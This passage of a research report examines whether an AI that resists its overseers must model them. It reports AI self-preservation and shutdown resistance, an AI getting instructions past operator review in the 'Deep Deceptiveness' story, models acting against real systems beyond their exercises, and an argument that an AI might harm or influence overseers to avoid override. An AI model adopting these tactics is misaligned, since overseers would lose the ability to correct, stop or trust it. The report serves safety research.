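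Worst-case play also assumes that the supervisor always wants the robot to fail. If the supervisor wants the parcel to arrive, the sign is probably accurate, and the robot takes little risk by relying on it. The robot can then safely benefit from a model of the supervisor, who has no reason to exploit its trust.

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private and then move at the same time. Players need allies, who may later betray them. In 2021, researchers at Meta trained a program entirely by self-play on a version of the game without negotiation, and its strategy didn't fit with the play of programs trained on human games. Meta's Cicero, published in 2022, therefore used a model of human play. It predicted the other players' moves from the board and their messages, and favored plans close to what people would do. Over 40 anonymous online games, it scored more than twice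 the average of its human opponents. Cicero's success shows that modeling the interferer can work in such a game, while the 2021 result is better evidence that a program needs some information about how people play. A program trained by self-play can find a strategy that works well among copies of itself, but people may follow different conventions.

The minimax theorem requires a list of each side's options, and nobody can list everything a real supervisor might do. The supervisor could shut both gates, remove the robot's battery or rewrite its software. If the robot's model of the game includes only "block north" and "block south", its guarantee of one half doesn't cover these actions.

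*When Actions Disappear* (2026) tested self-play programs against an adversary that could remove some of their actions, much as an overseer might withdraw an AI's permissions. In variants of Leduc poker, the adversary's advantage over random removal grew from a factor of 2.2 in a game with 50 states to 4.8 in one with 5,531. The programs didn't recover with further training.

A model of the interferer could help with such surprises because the robot can't use a record of past blocks to anticipate a tactic that the supervisor has never used. If the model included the supervisor's goal of keeping the robot in the depot overnight, the robot could predict that the supervisor would try something else when blocking a route failed. But a robot with a spare battery and a backup copy of its software might survive many of the same surprises without that information.

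## The argument that an AI which resists must represent its overseers

A robot with a spare battery and a backup copy of its software might keep working against a supervisor about whom it has no information. The good regulator theorem can seem to rule that out. Applied to an AI that resists people, the argument runs as follows:

1. An AI that reliably counters human intervention is a good regulator against it.
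2. A good regulator models what it regulates.
3. What the AI regulates includes its overseers.
4. Therefore, the AI represents its overseers.

The conclusion matters for safety only if it means that the AI has an internal representation of its overseers. If the argument worked, an inspector who found no such representation in an AI could rule out that the AI would reliably resist them.

### Testing the premises

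The first premise is true if "good" means reaching a goal. Wentworth judges this by expected utility, and Virgo and colleagues judge it by whether the AI stays within a target set. By either standard, an AI that keeps reaching its goal while people try to stop it is a good regulator almost by definition. The premise fails by the 1970 paper's own standard, low entropy, under which a robot that never leaves the depot scores perfectly.

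The premise assumes an AI that already resists, so it leaves open how common such AIs will be. Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, argues that the incentive to resist is very general. If an AI treats its goal as settled and expects no useful correction from people, any chance that they will override it lowers its expected result. For example, if a task takes 100 days and there is a 1% chance each day that someone will end it, the AI has a 37% chance of finishing. Clark accepts that this argument establishes an incentive but does not predict what an AI will do. Older arguments hold that a wide range of goals would give an AI a reason to preserve itself. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, objects that an AI may have many goals at once, including respect for people's preferences, and that staying switched on may serve some of them and harm others.

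The second premise depends on what "model" means, as the next table shows, and the third on what "regulates" means. In Conant and Ashby's scheme, a regulator controls an outcome, and the delivery robot can deliver its parcel on time without changing anything about the supervisor.

An AI does regulate its overseers if it resists them by changing what they do. Clark lists several ways for an AI to reduce the chance of an override, including removing the people who could order it, making itself indispensable to them and influencing them. The AI would choose among these by comparing their downsides. Clark adds that an AI that correctly values human welfare has no reason to wipe people out, but may still have a reason to make them less likely to use their power over it. If ten people can override an AI that adds up the welfare of eight billion, even serious harm to those ten hardly lowers the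 total.

So the third premise is true of an AI that talks its overseers out of stopping it, but not of one that routes around them. One could weaken the premise to say that overseers affect the outcome, which is nearly always true. But then it follows at most that the AI needs information about those effects, which for the robot means information about the gates.

### Where "model" changes its meaning

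Each sense of "model" gives a different second premise and a different conclusion:

| Sense of "model" | When is premise 2 true? | What the conclusion then means |
|---|---|---|
| Dependence of action on state | For optimal regulators without unnecessary randomness | The state of the overseers determines the AI's action, which may be the same in every state |
| Attributed model | For every good regulator | An observer can consistently ascribe beliefs about the overseers to the AI |
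| Recoverable model | For agents with low regret across enough different conditions | An observer can compute how the overseers behave, so far as their behavior changes the AI's best choices |
| Internal representation | When the regulator must keep early information that changes a later choice | The AI stores something about the overseers, if facts about them change its later choices |

The argument sounds convincing because it uses "model" in the senses from the top two rows to make the second premise general, then in the sense from the bottom row to make the conclusion important. Using one sense throughout doesn't fix it. If "model" means an attributed model, the second premise holds for every regulator, but the conclusion then applies equally to the machine bolted to the floor and the guard. The conclusion does matter if "model" means an internal representation, but then the second premise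 is false for the robot that always takes the tunnel.

Conant and Ashby make the same shift in their abstract, from a correspondence between actions and states to the conclusion "Making a model is thus necessary."

The argument also shifts what the AI is supposed to model. Even a regulator that must store information may need only an effect model or a disturbance model. To reach the conclusion, its proponents have to show that facts about the overseers as agents change the AI's best action, and that no cruder information would do as well. That depends on the overseers and the AI's options, so no general theorem about regulators can settle it.

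### Why people are harder to counter than gates

The best case for the conclusion therefore starts from the fact that people vary their methods, hide their intentions and respond to what the AI does.

Variety matters because a supervisor can switch methods, as when the supervisor removes the battery after failing to block a route. A robot with a separate response to each known method will fail when the supervisor tries a new one. Information about the supervisor's goal would help the robot anticipate many methods at once.

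Concealment is a bigger problem, because the robot may need to respond to the same event in opposite ways. Suppose the supervisor sometimes calls the robot in for a battery check. The check is real 80% of the time, and a robot that skips a real check will run out of power on the road. The other 20% of the time, the check is a pretext for switching the robot off. A robot that always goes in can make its delivery 80% of the time, and one that always refuses can make it 20% of the time. To do better than 80%, the robot needs a clue to the supervisor's intention, such as an earlier message ordering a replacement robot, and must remember it until the call comes. The theorem of Yamin and colleagues covers cases of this kind.

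That clue could still be just a correlation between messages and pretexts. But a supervisor who realizes that the robot reads the messages can order the replacement by telephone, or send a false order to see how the robot reacts. The robot therefore needs a model of the supervisor to judge how long the clue will stay reliable, as it would for any habit the supervisor might drop.

Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argue in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that breaking into secure systems, hiding activity and manipulating people are all much easier with a good psychological model of people, because such a model helps predict what they will overlook.

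These considerations support a narrower argument. If an AI stays reliable against many kinds of intervention, including concealed ones, while its overseers adapt to it, and if no single defense works against all those interventions, then it probably has an interferer model. The conclusion is only probable because the theorems about learned models and memory assume fixed probabilities or fixed habits and don't cover an opponent who keeps adapting. The condition about a single defense is needed because an AI with copies on thousands of computers that nobody can find has something like the tunnel, and its overseers' cleverness may make little difference.

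### People as one more obstacle

The case against the conclusion is that a general problem-solver can get past people without treating them differently from any other obstacle. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, described a pattern of this kind called "nearest unblocked strategy". *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, explains that when a designer adds a penalty to rule out an AI's best option, the AI switches to another, often the most similar one that avoids the penalty. For example, if designers tell an AI to make people happy but forbid it to give them heroin, it may find another drug with much the same effect.

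This depends on how many options there are. In tic-tac-toe, an AI barred from the center has no other square that works almost like it, and the designer can check this by listing all nine squares. Real situations usually have far too many options to list. The entry compares an AI that finds a close substitute for a forbidden option to people who respond to a new law by finding a practice that barely complies with it.

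Yudkowsky's pattern is about rules inside the AI's objective, but obstacles in the world can have the same effect. Suppose the robot has a map of five routes that take 10, 12, 15, 16 and 19 minutes. Each morning it tries the quickest route, marks it as closed if it can't get through, and tries the next. If a supervisor closes the four quickest routes, the robot still delivers by the fifth. For each route, the program stores the travel time and whether the route is closed, and it would do the same if floods had closed the roads. It has an effect model and several routes to try, but it doesn't use the supervisor's reasons in its calculations.

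Some formal arguments that an agent will resist shutdown also don't include the person who might shut it down. Thorstad discusses a theorem by the philosopher Elliott Thornley about an agent with a shutdown button. The agent can leave the button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or press it itself. Suppose the chance of shutdown is 20% if the agent leaves the button alone and 5% if it tries to prevent pressing, and that finishing its task is worth 10 points and being shut down is worth none. It can expect 8 points if it leaves the button alone and 9.5 if it interferes. Thornley proves that, under certain assumptions about its preferences, an agent that prefers the button to stay unpressed and doesn't care how that comes about will reliably choose to interfere. The agent needs to know how its actions change the probability of shutdown, but not who might press the button or why.

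A case from artificial life research shows that even a hidden test can fail against something with no model of the tester. In 2000, according to *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception*, the computer scientist Charles Ofria wanted to limit how fast simulated organisms copied themselves. His program paused after each mutation, measured the mutant's copying rate in a separate test environment, and deleted the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Organisms evolved that stopped copying themselves in the test environment and started again after release. Making the test environment harder to detect didn't solve the problem. *Thoughts On (Solving) Deep Deception* reports that Ofria finally solved it by watching for the unwanted behavior itself and stopping it when it began.

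The organisms had information about which environment they were in but none about Ofria. Still, they succeeded only after a long series of deletions had removed every variant that responded wrongly. Developers could accidentally produce the same result by repeatedly retraining an AI until it passed their tests. But this kind of selection adapts only after a new test has caught many variants, so it doesn't explain how a single AI could beat a new test on its first attempt.

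### The operators in "Deep Deceptiveness"

Nate Soares, another AI safety researcher, imagined how a single AI might do so in *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023). In the story, an AI designs experiments and sends instructions to a laboratory that people run. Its developers have trained it to stop any line of thought that leads toward deceiving them. The AI notices that longer instructions take longer to come back. This is because the operators are reviewing them, but the AI's training keeps it from thinking about that. From its records, it estimates a more than 1% chance that its next message will lock up the laboratory for 200 years.

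The AI therefore treats the delay as a technical fault. It looks for the kinds of instructions that cause delays and finds that both length and novelty contribute. When its thoughts keep breaking off, another part of the AI tries a method that has worked on other problems. It represents the situation as a network of points and weighted links, then searches for a path to the goal. The path it finds is to send about a dozen smaller requests first and then the long one on a particular weekday. This gets the instructions past review, although the AI has never had a thought that would have counted as deceptive in training.

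Soares argues that deceiving the operators would help the AI reach its goals whether or not the AI thinks of it as deception. An AI that uses general methods, such as looking at a problem from another angle, will tend to find ways to get that benefit. Training the AI against each recognizable form of deception doesn't remove the benefit, and training it against the general methods would make it much less useful.

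The story is weaker evidence than it first appears that an AI can resist without modeling its overseers. The network includes a point for each operator, and the weights on its links represent how carefully each operator checks the AI's messages. The AI therefore represents its overseers, but only as things that let messages through at different rates. In this report's terms, this is a disturbance model, or at most a very thin interferer model that covers how people respond but not what they know or want. An inspector might find it by searching the AI for any information about the operators, but would miss it by searching only for thoughts about deceiving people.

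Soares calls the story fanciful and expects real AIs to think in stranger ways. Mark Xu, a researcher who commented on a draft, asked why the nearest unblocked strategy would be a translation into a network and not something more mundane, and Soares agreed that the question was fair. In a more mundane version, an AI could learn to split long messages into short ones because short ones come back sooner. It would then avoid much of the review without any information about the operators.

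Both the route planner and the laboratory AI can adjust after an obstacle appears. Permanent shutdown removes that chance, so an AI has to anticipate it or have a defense already in place. Anticipating it doesn't always require a model of the interferer, since a calendar entry for a 5 p.m. server shutdown would be enough. But if the overseers keep their plans secret and get the first attempt right, an AI that only reacts to obstacles will be shut down. General problem-solving can therefore explain much resistance, but it is a less convincing explanation of reliable resistance to people who plan ahead.

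### What AI without models of people would gain

Kumar and Garrabrant proposed more work on AI without human models, by which they mainly meant models of how people judge things, such as a system that predicts whether someone will approve of an outcome. They focused on these because much safety research trains AI on human feedback, which teaches the AI about the people judging it.

Their first argument concerns independent checks. Suppose an AI designs a city's transit system and experts then review the design. If the AI has no information about what impresses experts, their approval is good evidence that the design works. For example, if half of its designs are good, and the experts approve 90% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones, then 82% of the approved designs are good. If the AI has learned what impresses experts, and they now approve 80% of its bad designs, that share falls to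 53%.

That benefit concerns how much reviewers can learn from the AI's work, so it doesn't depend on whether resistance requires a model of people. Neither does another of their arguments, that a bug in a system with detailed information about human values could lead to worse outcomes than a bug in a system that only solves abstract puzzles. Manipulation would also be harder for an AI with little information about people.

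The gain against other kinds of resistance is smaller. An AI that knew nothing about people could still copy itself to another computer to make its task more likely to succeed, or find another route when someone withdrew its access to a file. Independent checks also wouldn't stay fully independent. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that if people reject flawed designs and then adjust the AI until its designs pass, the process favors designs that fool them. The same kind of selection defeated Ofria's test.

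Kumar and Garrabrant also acknowledged drawbacks to the proposal. It is hard to tell an AI what to do without letting it learn what people want, and an AI designing a good transit system would need to know how people travel. Even puzzles contain some information about their designers. They suggested that an AI trained in a computer-generated world would be less likely to learn about people than one trained on human text and video. Developers train today's leading language models on human data, so the proposal is now more relevant to specialized systems for tasks such as engineering or mathematics.

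### The off-switch game

A model of people can also make an AI easier to stop. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that wants whatever a person wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once and bypass the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, which gives the person a chance to switch it off.

Suppose a delivery is worth 4 points to the people it serves on 80% of mornings. On the other 20% the parcel is leaking, and delivering it is worth −6. The robot can't tell which kind of morning it is. If it acts at once, it can expect 0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 6 = 2 points. Switching itself off gives zero. The value of waiting depends on what it assumes about the supervisor:

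| What the robot assumes about the supervisor | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switches it off on a random 20% of mornings | 2 | 1.6 | Bypass the supervisor |
| Switches it off exactly when the parcel is leaking | 2 | 3.2 | Wait |
| Makes the right decision 90% of the time | 2 | 2.76 | Wait |
| Makes the right decision 70% of the time | 2 | 1.88 | Bypass the supervisor |

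In the first two rows, the supervisor switches the robot off equally often. A robot with only a disturbance model, which contains only that frequency, would bypass the supervisor. A robot that also models the supervisor's decision as depending on the leak would wait. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make the general point that a robot loses its positive incentive to wait if it treats the person as an ordinary part of the environment, like lightning that strikes at random.

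The robot's uncertainty is just as important. If it were sure that the delivery was worth 4, waiting for the supervisor could not help, and it would do worse by waiting if the supervisor might make a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car that has good reason not to give an off switch to the toddler it is taking to preschool. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar result in a version where the person first communicates a preference. If that person is not fully rational, the robot will keep its switch working only if it is uncertain about what the person wants.

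Other recent papers describe limits to what the game shows. *The Oversight Game* (2025) cites a result by Garber and colleagues that private information can lead even an AI with the right goal to resist shutdown. The last row of the table suggests why. A supervisor who can't see what the robot sees will sometimes make the wrong decision, and a robot that expects this often enough does better by acting alone. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) objects that the game assumes an AI that already tries to satisfy a person's preferences, which nobody yet knows how to ensure. A robot that cared only about punctuality could have the same accurate model of the supervisor and use it to hide the leak.

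An AI also doesn't need a model of human preferences to defer. Aran Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives the AI separate safety goals that take priority over its task. One part of the design penalizes any first move that permanently removes future options. The off switch counts as working if the AI shuts down after waiting and then receiving the command "off". Checking this requires a model of the switch's effects, but no information about why anyone would use it. Thorstad gives the example of a dog that wants to eat something disgusting it has found but drops it when asked. An AI could likewise prefer to continue its task in general, but prefer to stop when someone asks.

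### What inspectors could infer

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use, and one kind relies on the AI being unable to *scheme*, meaning secretly work against the people in charge of it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) includes a case of this kind, based on the premise that scheming requires both great skill at stealth and basic *situational awareness*, which includes knowledge about language models and how people deploy them. It also notes a possible objection, that a misaligned AI without situational awareness could still cause harm. The route planner supports that objection, at least for harm that results from getting past an obstacle. The case is stronger because it also relies on code review and physical controls, which don't depend on what the AI represents.

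*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) argues that situational awareness comes in degrees, and that tools and memory can add to it after developers have tested the model alone. An AI with no stored information about its overseers could acquire some soon after deployment by reading their email.

Finding a representation of overseers would also be weak evidence that an AI would resist. Models trained on human writing would be expected to represent people anyway, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that leading models are starting to show situational awareness reliably in tests. Suppose that 95% of AIs that would resist contain such a representation, and so do 90% of those that wouldn't. An inspector who initially saw a 10% chance that an AI would resist should raise that estimate only to about 10.5% after finding the representation.

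How the AI uses the information is better evidence. An inspector could alter what the AI stores about its overseers and see which way its choices shift. If the punctual robot lost the information that its supervisor stops parcels that leak, it would no longer hide the leak. If the robot in the off-switch game lost the same information and kept only a record of how often shutdowns happen, it would start to bypass the supervisor.

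## Evidence from trained AI systems

Experiments can show which kinds of model trained systems learn in practice. In the earliest experiments, simple programs learned to avoid interruption without any information about who was interrupting them. In later ones, researchers looked for information inside a system and then altered that information.

### Learning to avoid interruption

In *reinforcement learning*, a program learns by trial and error which actions bring it reward. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a hypothetical warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and when the robot is out in the rain, a person shuts it down and carries it inside, so it gets no reward. A trip outside therefore brings an average reward of 0.5, and the robot learns to stay indoors.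 It would learn the same thing if a trapdoor, rather than a person, ended half of its trips without reward.

Whether a program picks up this bias depends on how it learns. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard methods, both estimate how much future reward each action leads to. Suppose going forward from a corridor is worth 10 points, standing still is worth nothing, and a person forces the robot to stand still half the time. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best available next action, so it values the corridor at 10. Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, so its estimate averages 5, and a robot using it will choose a detour worth 7 instead.

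Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning eventually learns the policy that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it, as long as the interruptions leave it enough chances to explore. They also showed how to modify Sarsa to do the same. Neither method stores anything about the person who interrupts. Interruptions affect standard Sarsa's value estimates only through how often they happen and how much reward they remove.

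In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned the problem into a test. An agent crosses a small grid to a goal worth 50 points and loses 1 point per step. One square on the way has a 50% chance of freezing the agent until the episode ends at step 100. The agent can first step on a button that turns the freezing off, but this makes the trip longer. In the version used in *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), an agent that reaches the goal earns 42 points by the direct route and 38 by way of the button. A frozen agent scores −100, so the direct route averages −29.

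Leike and colleagues trained two programs on the grid. A2C, which like Sarsa learns from its actual behavior, learned to press the button. Rainbow, a descendant of Q-learning, was indifferent to the interruptions, as Orseau and Armstrong's theory predicted. To get this result, Leike and colleagues had to modify Rainbow slightly so that it learned from the move the interruption imposed rather than the one it had tried to make.

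In the test's story, someone stops the robot so that it doesn't run into other warehouse workers, but the simulation contains no people. A2C therefore learned to disable an off switch using only an effect model. This was an easy case, though, because one precaution always works, as the tunnel did for the delivery robot.

Two other tests in the set come closer to involving a person. In one, the agent loses points for taking a shortcut only if a supervisor is present, which the agent can see. Both programs learned to take the shortcut when the supervisor was absent. They had to distinguish the two conditions, but the "supervisor" was a single random bit, and they would have learned the same behavior from a warning lamp. In the other test, a "foe" predicts from the agent's past choices which of two boxes it will open, and hides the reward in the other box. A2C learned to choose at random with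 equal odds, which is the minimax strategy, and did almost as well as possible. It learned this without a model of how the foe makes its predictions.

These results are now mainly of historical interest. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) extended the theory to several agents that learn together. More recently, researchers have given the same grids to agents built on language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) includes both the off switch and the absent supervisor. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* describes the grid to its agent without mentioning safety, so the agent has to learn from experience what is dangerous. It also turns the problems into more realistic tasks, such as moving a database.

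Unlike A2C, which started with no information, a language model has learned from a great deal of text about off switches and the people who use them. If a language model presses the button, the simplicity of the grid therefore no longer rules out that it has a model of the interferer.

### Reading and altering what a network stores

An internal representation has to carry information and affect what the system does, so researchers usually test for it in two steps. First they fit a *probe*, a simple formula for predicting some fact from a network's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it runs. Then they change those numbers and see whether the network's behavior changes to match.

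In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) used probes on a program that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The program was *model-free*, meaning its designers had not given it a simulator for trying out moves in advance. For each square of the board, the researchers used the probes to try to read whether the program would later step there, whether it would push a box off the square, and in which direction.

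The probes did far better with the program's activations than with the board alone. Their combined readings formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the program replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When Bush and colleagues made the program wait five steps before its first move, the routes predicted its later actions better.

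The researchers then built puzzles with a short route and a long one, and altered the network's activations to represent the program as never using the short route. The program took the long route in 90% to 99% of cases, depending on which layer they altered. Random changes of similar size produced this result in only about 30% of cases. The same method worked less reliably on the program's plans for boxes, succeeding in 56% to 81% of cases.

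The program therefore had an internal representation of its future moves and their effects on the boxes, and it could adapt its plans when walls appeared or disappeared. It was much like the robot with a map of five routes, except that it learned to plan by itself. It had no information about why a wall had appeared, so it would have treated a wall that a person dropped in its way like any other wall. Bush and colleagues found similar planning in a second game and in another type of network, but they leave open whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

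Other experiments have looked for the posteriors that a memory must distinguish under Wentworth's theorem. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to predict symbols from a process with hidden states. One of their simple examples repeats 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who sees two zeros in a row knows that the second was the fixed one and that a 1 comes next. With harder processes, even the best observer can only assign probabilities to the hidden states.

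Shai and colleagues could read these posteriors from the activations. In one process, many different posteriors lead to the same prediction for the next symbol and differ only in what they imply about later symbols. Distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between posteriors (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but poorly matched distances between next-symbol predictions (R² = 0.31). The network's internal states preserved distinctions that matter only for predicting later symbols, as Wentworth's theorem would suggest.

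Large language models do something similar with processes they weren't trained on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, gave six open models sequences of 20,000 symbols from 40 hidden processes, 30 of them newly invented. Probes recovered the posteriors with an R² between 0.83 and 0.99. Balcells and colleagues then replaced the posterior in the activations with one that a different history would have produced. The model's next prediction shifted to fit the new posterior, but inserting a random posterior didn't cause that shift.

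The intervention doesn't show that the models use the whole posterior, because the part needed to predict the next symbol could account for the shift on its own. Balcells and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the rest influences later predictions. They also chose processes with little randomness, so other processes might give weaker results.

The models in these experiments had, in effect, a disturbance model. They tracked the hidden state of whatever was producing the symbols, regardless of whether it was a person or a program. They only predicted the process and did not regulate anything.

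### Street maps and detours

A system can predict well and still fail when someone interferes with it. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan, a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One learned from shortest routes, one from shortest routes with simulated variations in traffic, and one from random wandering. All chose legal turns nearly 100% of the time. The one trained on shortest routes found the true shortest route for 97% of new trips.

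Vafa and colleagues then forced detours on them. At some proportion of turns, they replaced the transformer's choice with the legal turn that it rated least likely. This is a simple interferer who reacts to the system. The table gives the share of trips that were still valid routes:

| Trained on | No detours | 1% of turns | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest routes | 99% | 66% | 6% | 0 | 0 |
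| Shortest routes with varied traffic | 96% | 64% | 4% | 0 | 0 |
| Random wandering | 99% | 100% | 100% | 93% | 51% |

The transformers trained on efficient trips almost always failed when one turn in ten was outside their control. The one trained on wandering routes had training data that covered far more of the city from unusual positions, and it handled all but the heaviest interference.

Even so, Vafa and colleagues concluded that the model was very far from having recovered the true street map. The map they reconstructed from its routes had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. A model that treated two routes to the same intersection as equivalent would allow the same continuations after both. In their tests, this model did so only about half the time.

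Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate map inside the same transformer. A probe could identify 99.6% of the intersections at least nine times in ten. They then changed the taxi's position in the activations to another intersection one turn from its goal. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the transformer chose the turn that was correct from the new position in more than half of the trials. They also found an internal compass that represented the direction of the destination. Without it, the taxi still made legal turns but seldom reached distant destinations.

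The failures occurred because the transformer lost track of the taxi's position. It stores thousands of intersections as overlapping patterns, so when the signal for the true position is weak, the signal for a wrong one can be stronger. Detours weaken the correct signal because they leave the taxi far from its goal after many turns, which rarely happened in the training data. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout each ride, the success rate in their version of the detour test rose from 63% to 72%. The two-routes test had also been misleading, because the transformer had correctly placed the taxi at the same intersection for both routes in all 146 pairs they examined, including the 94 that failed the test.

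In the transformers trained on efficient routes, the same kind of probe could reliably identify only 13% to 17% of intersections. Vafa and colleagues' verdict therefore seems right for these transformers but wrong for the one trained on wandering. This fits the theorems about competence under many conditions, since the transformers without a good map were also the ones that couldn't handle detours.

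The case also shows that a model recovered from a system's behavior can be less accurate than the system's internal model. The theorems guarantee an accurate recovered model only if the system performs well, and here the system's mistakes made the map that observers computed from its behavior inaccurate. An inspector who saw an AI respond clumsily to its overseers could similarly conclude, wrongly, that it had no information about them.

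A model can also predict well without having learned the law that governs what it predicts. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits until it could predict the paths of planets in new solar systems. They then trained it further on a small set of examples to output the gravitational force on a planet. Its outputs implied a nonsensical law of gravity, which changed with the sample of data. The transformer behaved as though it had learned a collection of shortcuts for predicting orbits rather than the single law behind them.

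An AI might likewise have no information about what its overseers want and still predict accurately when they will step in. Testing this would require putting the AI in a new situation where the overseers' past habits suggest one response and their aims suggest another.

### Whether language models encode that someone is testing them

Developers usually test an AI before releasing it, and an AI that could recognize a test might behave well only during the test. Researchers call this recognition *evaluation awareness*. *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews earlier work which found that evaluation awareness is more pronounced in larger models, that probes can detect it, and that altering it can change a model's behavior.

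*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which researchers fitted probes on six open models to distinguish standard test questions from requests typed by real users. The best probe for each model ranked a random test question above a random user request more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for pure guessing. Yet the models hardly ever mentioned that they might be in a test. Another AI rated their answers for signs of this on a scale from 0 to 3, and gave at least 93.9% of them a zero.

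When the researchers pushed the activations in the direction the probe had found, the ratings rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points, so the signal has some effect on what models write. The researchers also followed a family of models through several stages of training. The signal was already present in the base model, which has only learned to predict text, so it can't have originated in the later training that turns a base model into an assistant.

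None of this requires much information about the people running the test. The test questions came from collections that included school math problems, and the user requests came from a collection of ordinary chats, so a probe could separate many of them by style.

A second study, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), makes surface style a less likely explanation. After researchers rewrote the prompts, one model's accuracy in saying whether it was being tested fell from 57.5% to 33.8%, but a probe fitted to the original prompts still scored at least 98% on the rewritten ones. The information was still in the model, although it no longer used it to answer correctly. Altering this signal in a model with 8 billion parameters also shifted its behavior on three other tasks, while random alterations had no effect. On one of these tasks, the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful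 answers changed by 7.5 percentage points.

Researchers can also change how a model interprets its situation by describing that situation in the prompt. *Value Leakage* (2026) added a note to every prompt identifying it as part of an evaluation of the model's behavior. Almost all the models then mentioned testing more often, and their measured bias toward their own values shrank a great deal. This shows that a model's behavior can depend on whether it has been told about an observer. But the note may work only because such announcements tend to come before careful answers in training text.

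A signal for "this is a test" could therefore be as simple as the one Ofria's simulated organisms relied on. It would be part of a model of the interferer if it helped an AI predict what the testers would notice or how they would use the results. An experiment could test for this by keeping the question the same and changing only who will read the answer and what that reader already knows.

### Language models that keep working when told to stop

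*Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, a study by Palisade Research, covers more than 100,000 trials with thirteen language models. Each model had a simple task and faced a shutdown before it could finish. Several models, including Grok 4, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes actively prevented the shutdown to complete the task.

Rates of resistance differed a lot between models and varied with the strength and clarity of the instruction to allow the shutdown. Models were less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This surprised the researchers, since one might expect standing instructions to carry more weight.

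In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Rajamanoharan and Nanda examined Gemini 2.5 Pro in the same setting. They concluded from the model's written reasoning that it resisted shutdown in a misguided attempt to complete what it treated as its main goal. When they added an instruction that complying with shutdown took priority, the resistance vanished. They took this as evidence that unclear instructions, rather than a drive for self-preservation, explained the behavior.

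Palisade's researchers replied that they also thought the models were trying to finish a task, and that they had never claimed to have found a will to survive. But they disagreed about how much it helps to make the instructions clearer. In their own tests, telling models that shutdown took priority over every other instruction did not eliminate resistance, and OpenAI's reasoning models still resisted often.

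Other critics doubted that the original instructions were unclear. If a teacher tells students to let go of their pens when someone comes to collect them, a student who hides a pen hasn't misunderstood the instruction. On this view, the models registered that avoiding shutdown would help them finish, and the added sentence gave them a strong enough reason not to avoid it.

The results don't settle whether ambiguous instructions explain the resistance, because a sentence that gives shutdown priority makes the instruction both clearer and stronger. One critic suggested giving a model its goal through training instead of the prompt. The shutdown order would then have no other instruction to conflict with, so any remaining resistance would be harder to attribute to ambiguity.

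On either account, resisting takes little information about people. A model needs information that shutdown would end its task and that some available action would prevent this, which is an effect model like the one A2C learned for its button. Complying may take more, because a model that gives way when someone clarifies the priorities is using information about which of two instructions matters more to that person. Similarly, the robot in the off-switch game waited for its supervisor because it had information about why the supervisor would stop it.

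Outside these experiments, models have also pursued tasks further than their developers intended. In 2026, Anthropic found that some of its Claude models had acted against real computer systems during security exercises. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, attacked a real company's website in four runs. Few of the 481 million transcripts Anthropic scanned can have involved an accidental connection, so the size of the scan doesn't show that such behavior is rare when one occurs.

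Anthropic wrote in its own assessment that the models never departed from their assigned exercises, sometimes tried to stop, and never tried to hide what they had done. It then edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged that real harm was now more likely but still took offensive actions. A model can therefore mention a risk to people without the mention affecting its actions, so references to people in an AI's reasoning don't establish that it has an internal representation of them.

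The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a similar case in which a model kept trying to cheat on an exercise that a configuration error had made impossible. One of its attempts set off a security alert but did no damage.

These incidents look more like the delivery robot trying its next route than a contest with an opponent. The models had a task and kept looking for ways to finish it. That is the simplest explanation, but a model with information about its overseers might have done the same thing, since nothing in these accounts shows that it would have needed to act differently.

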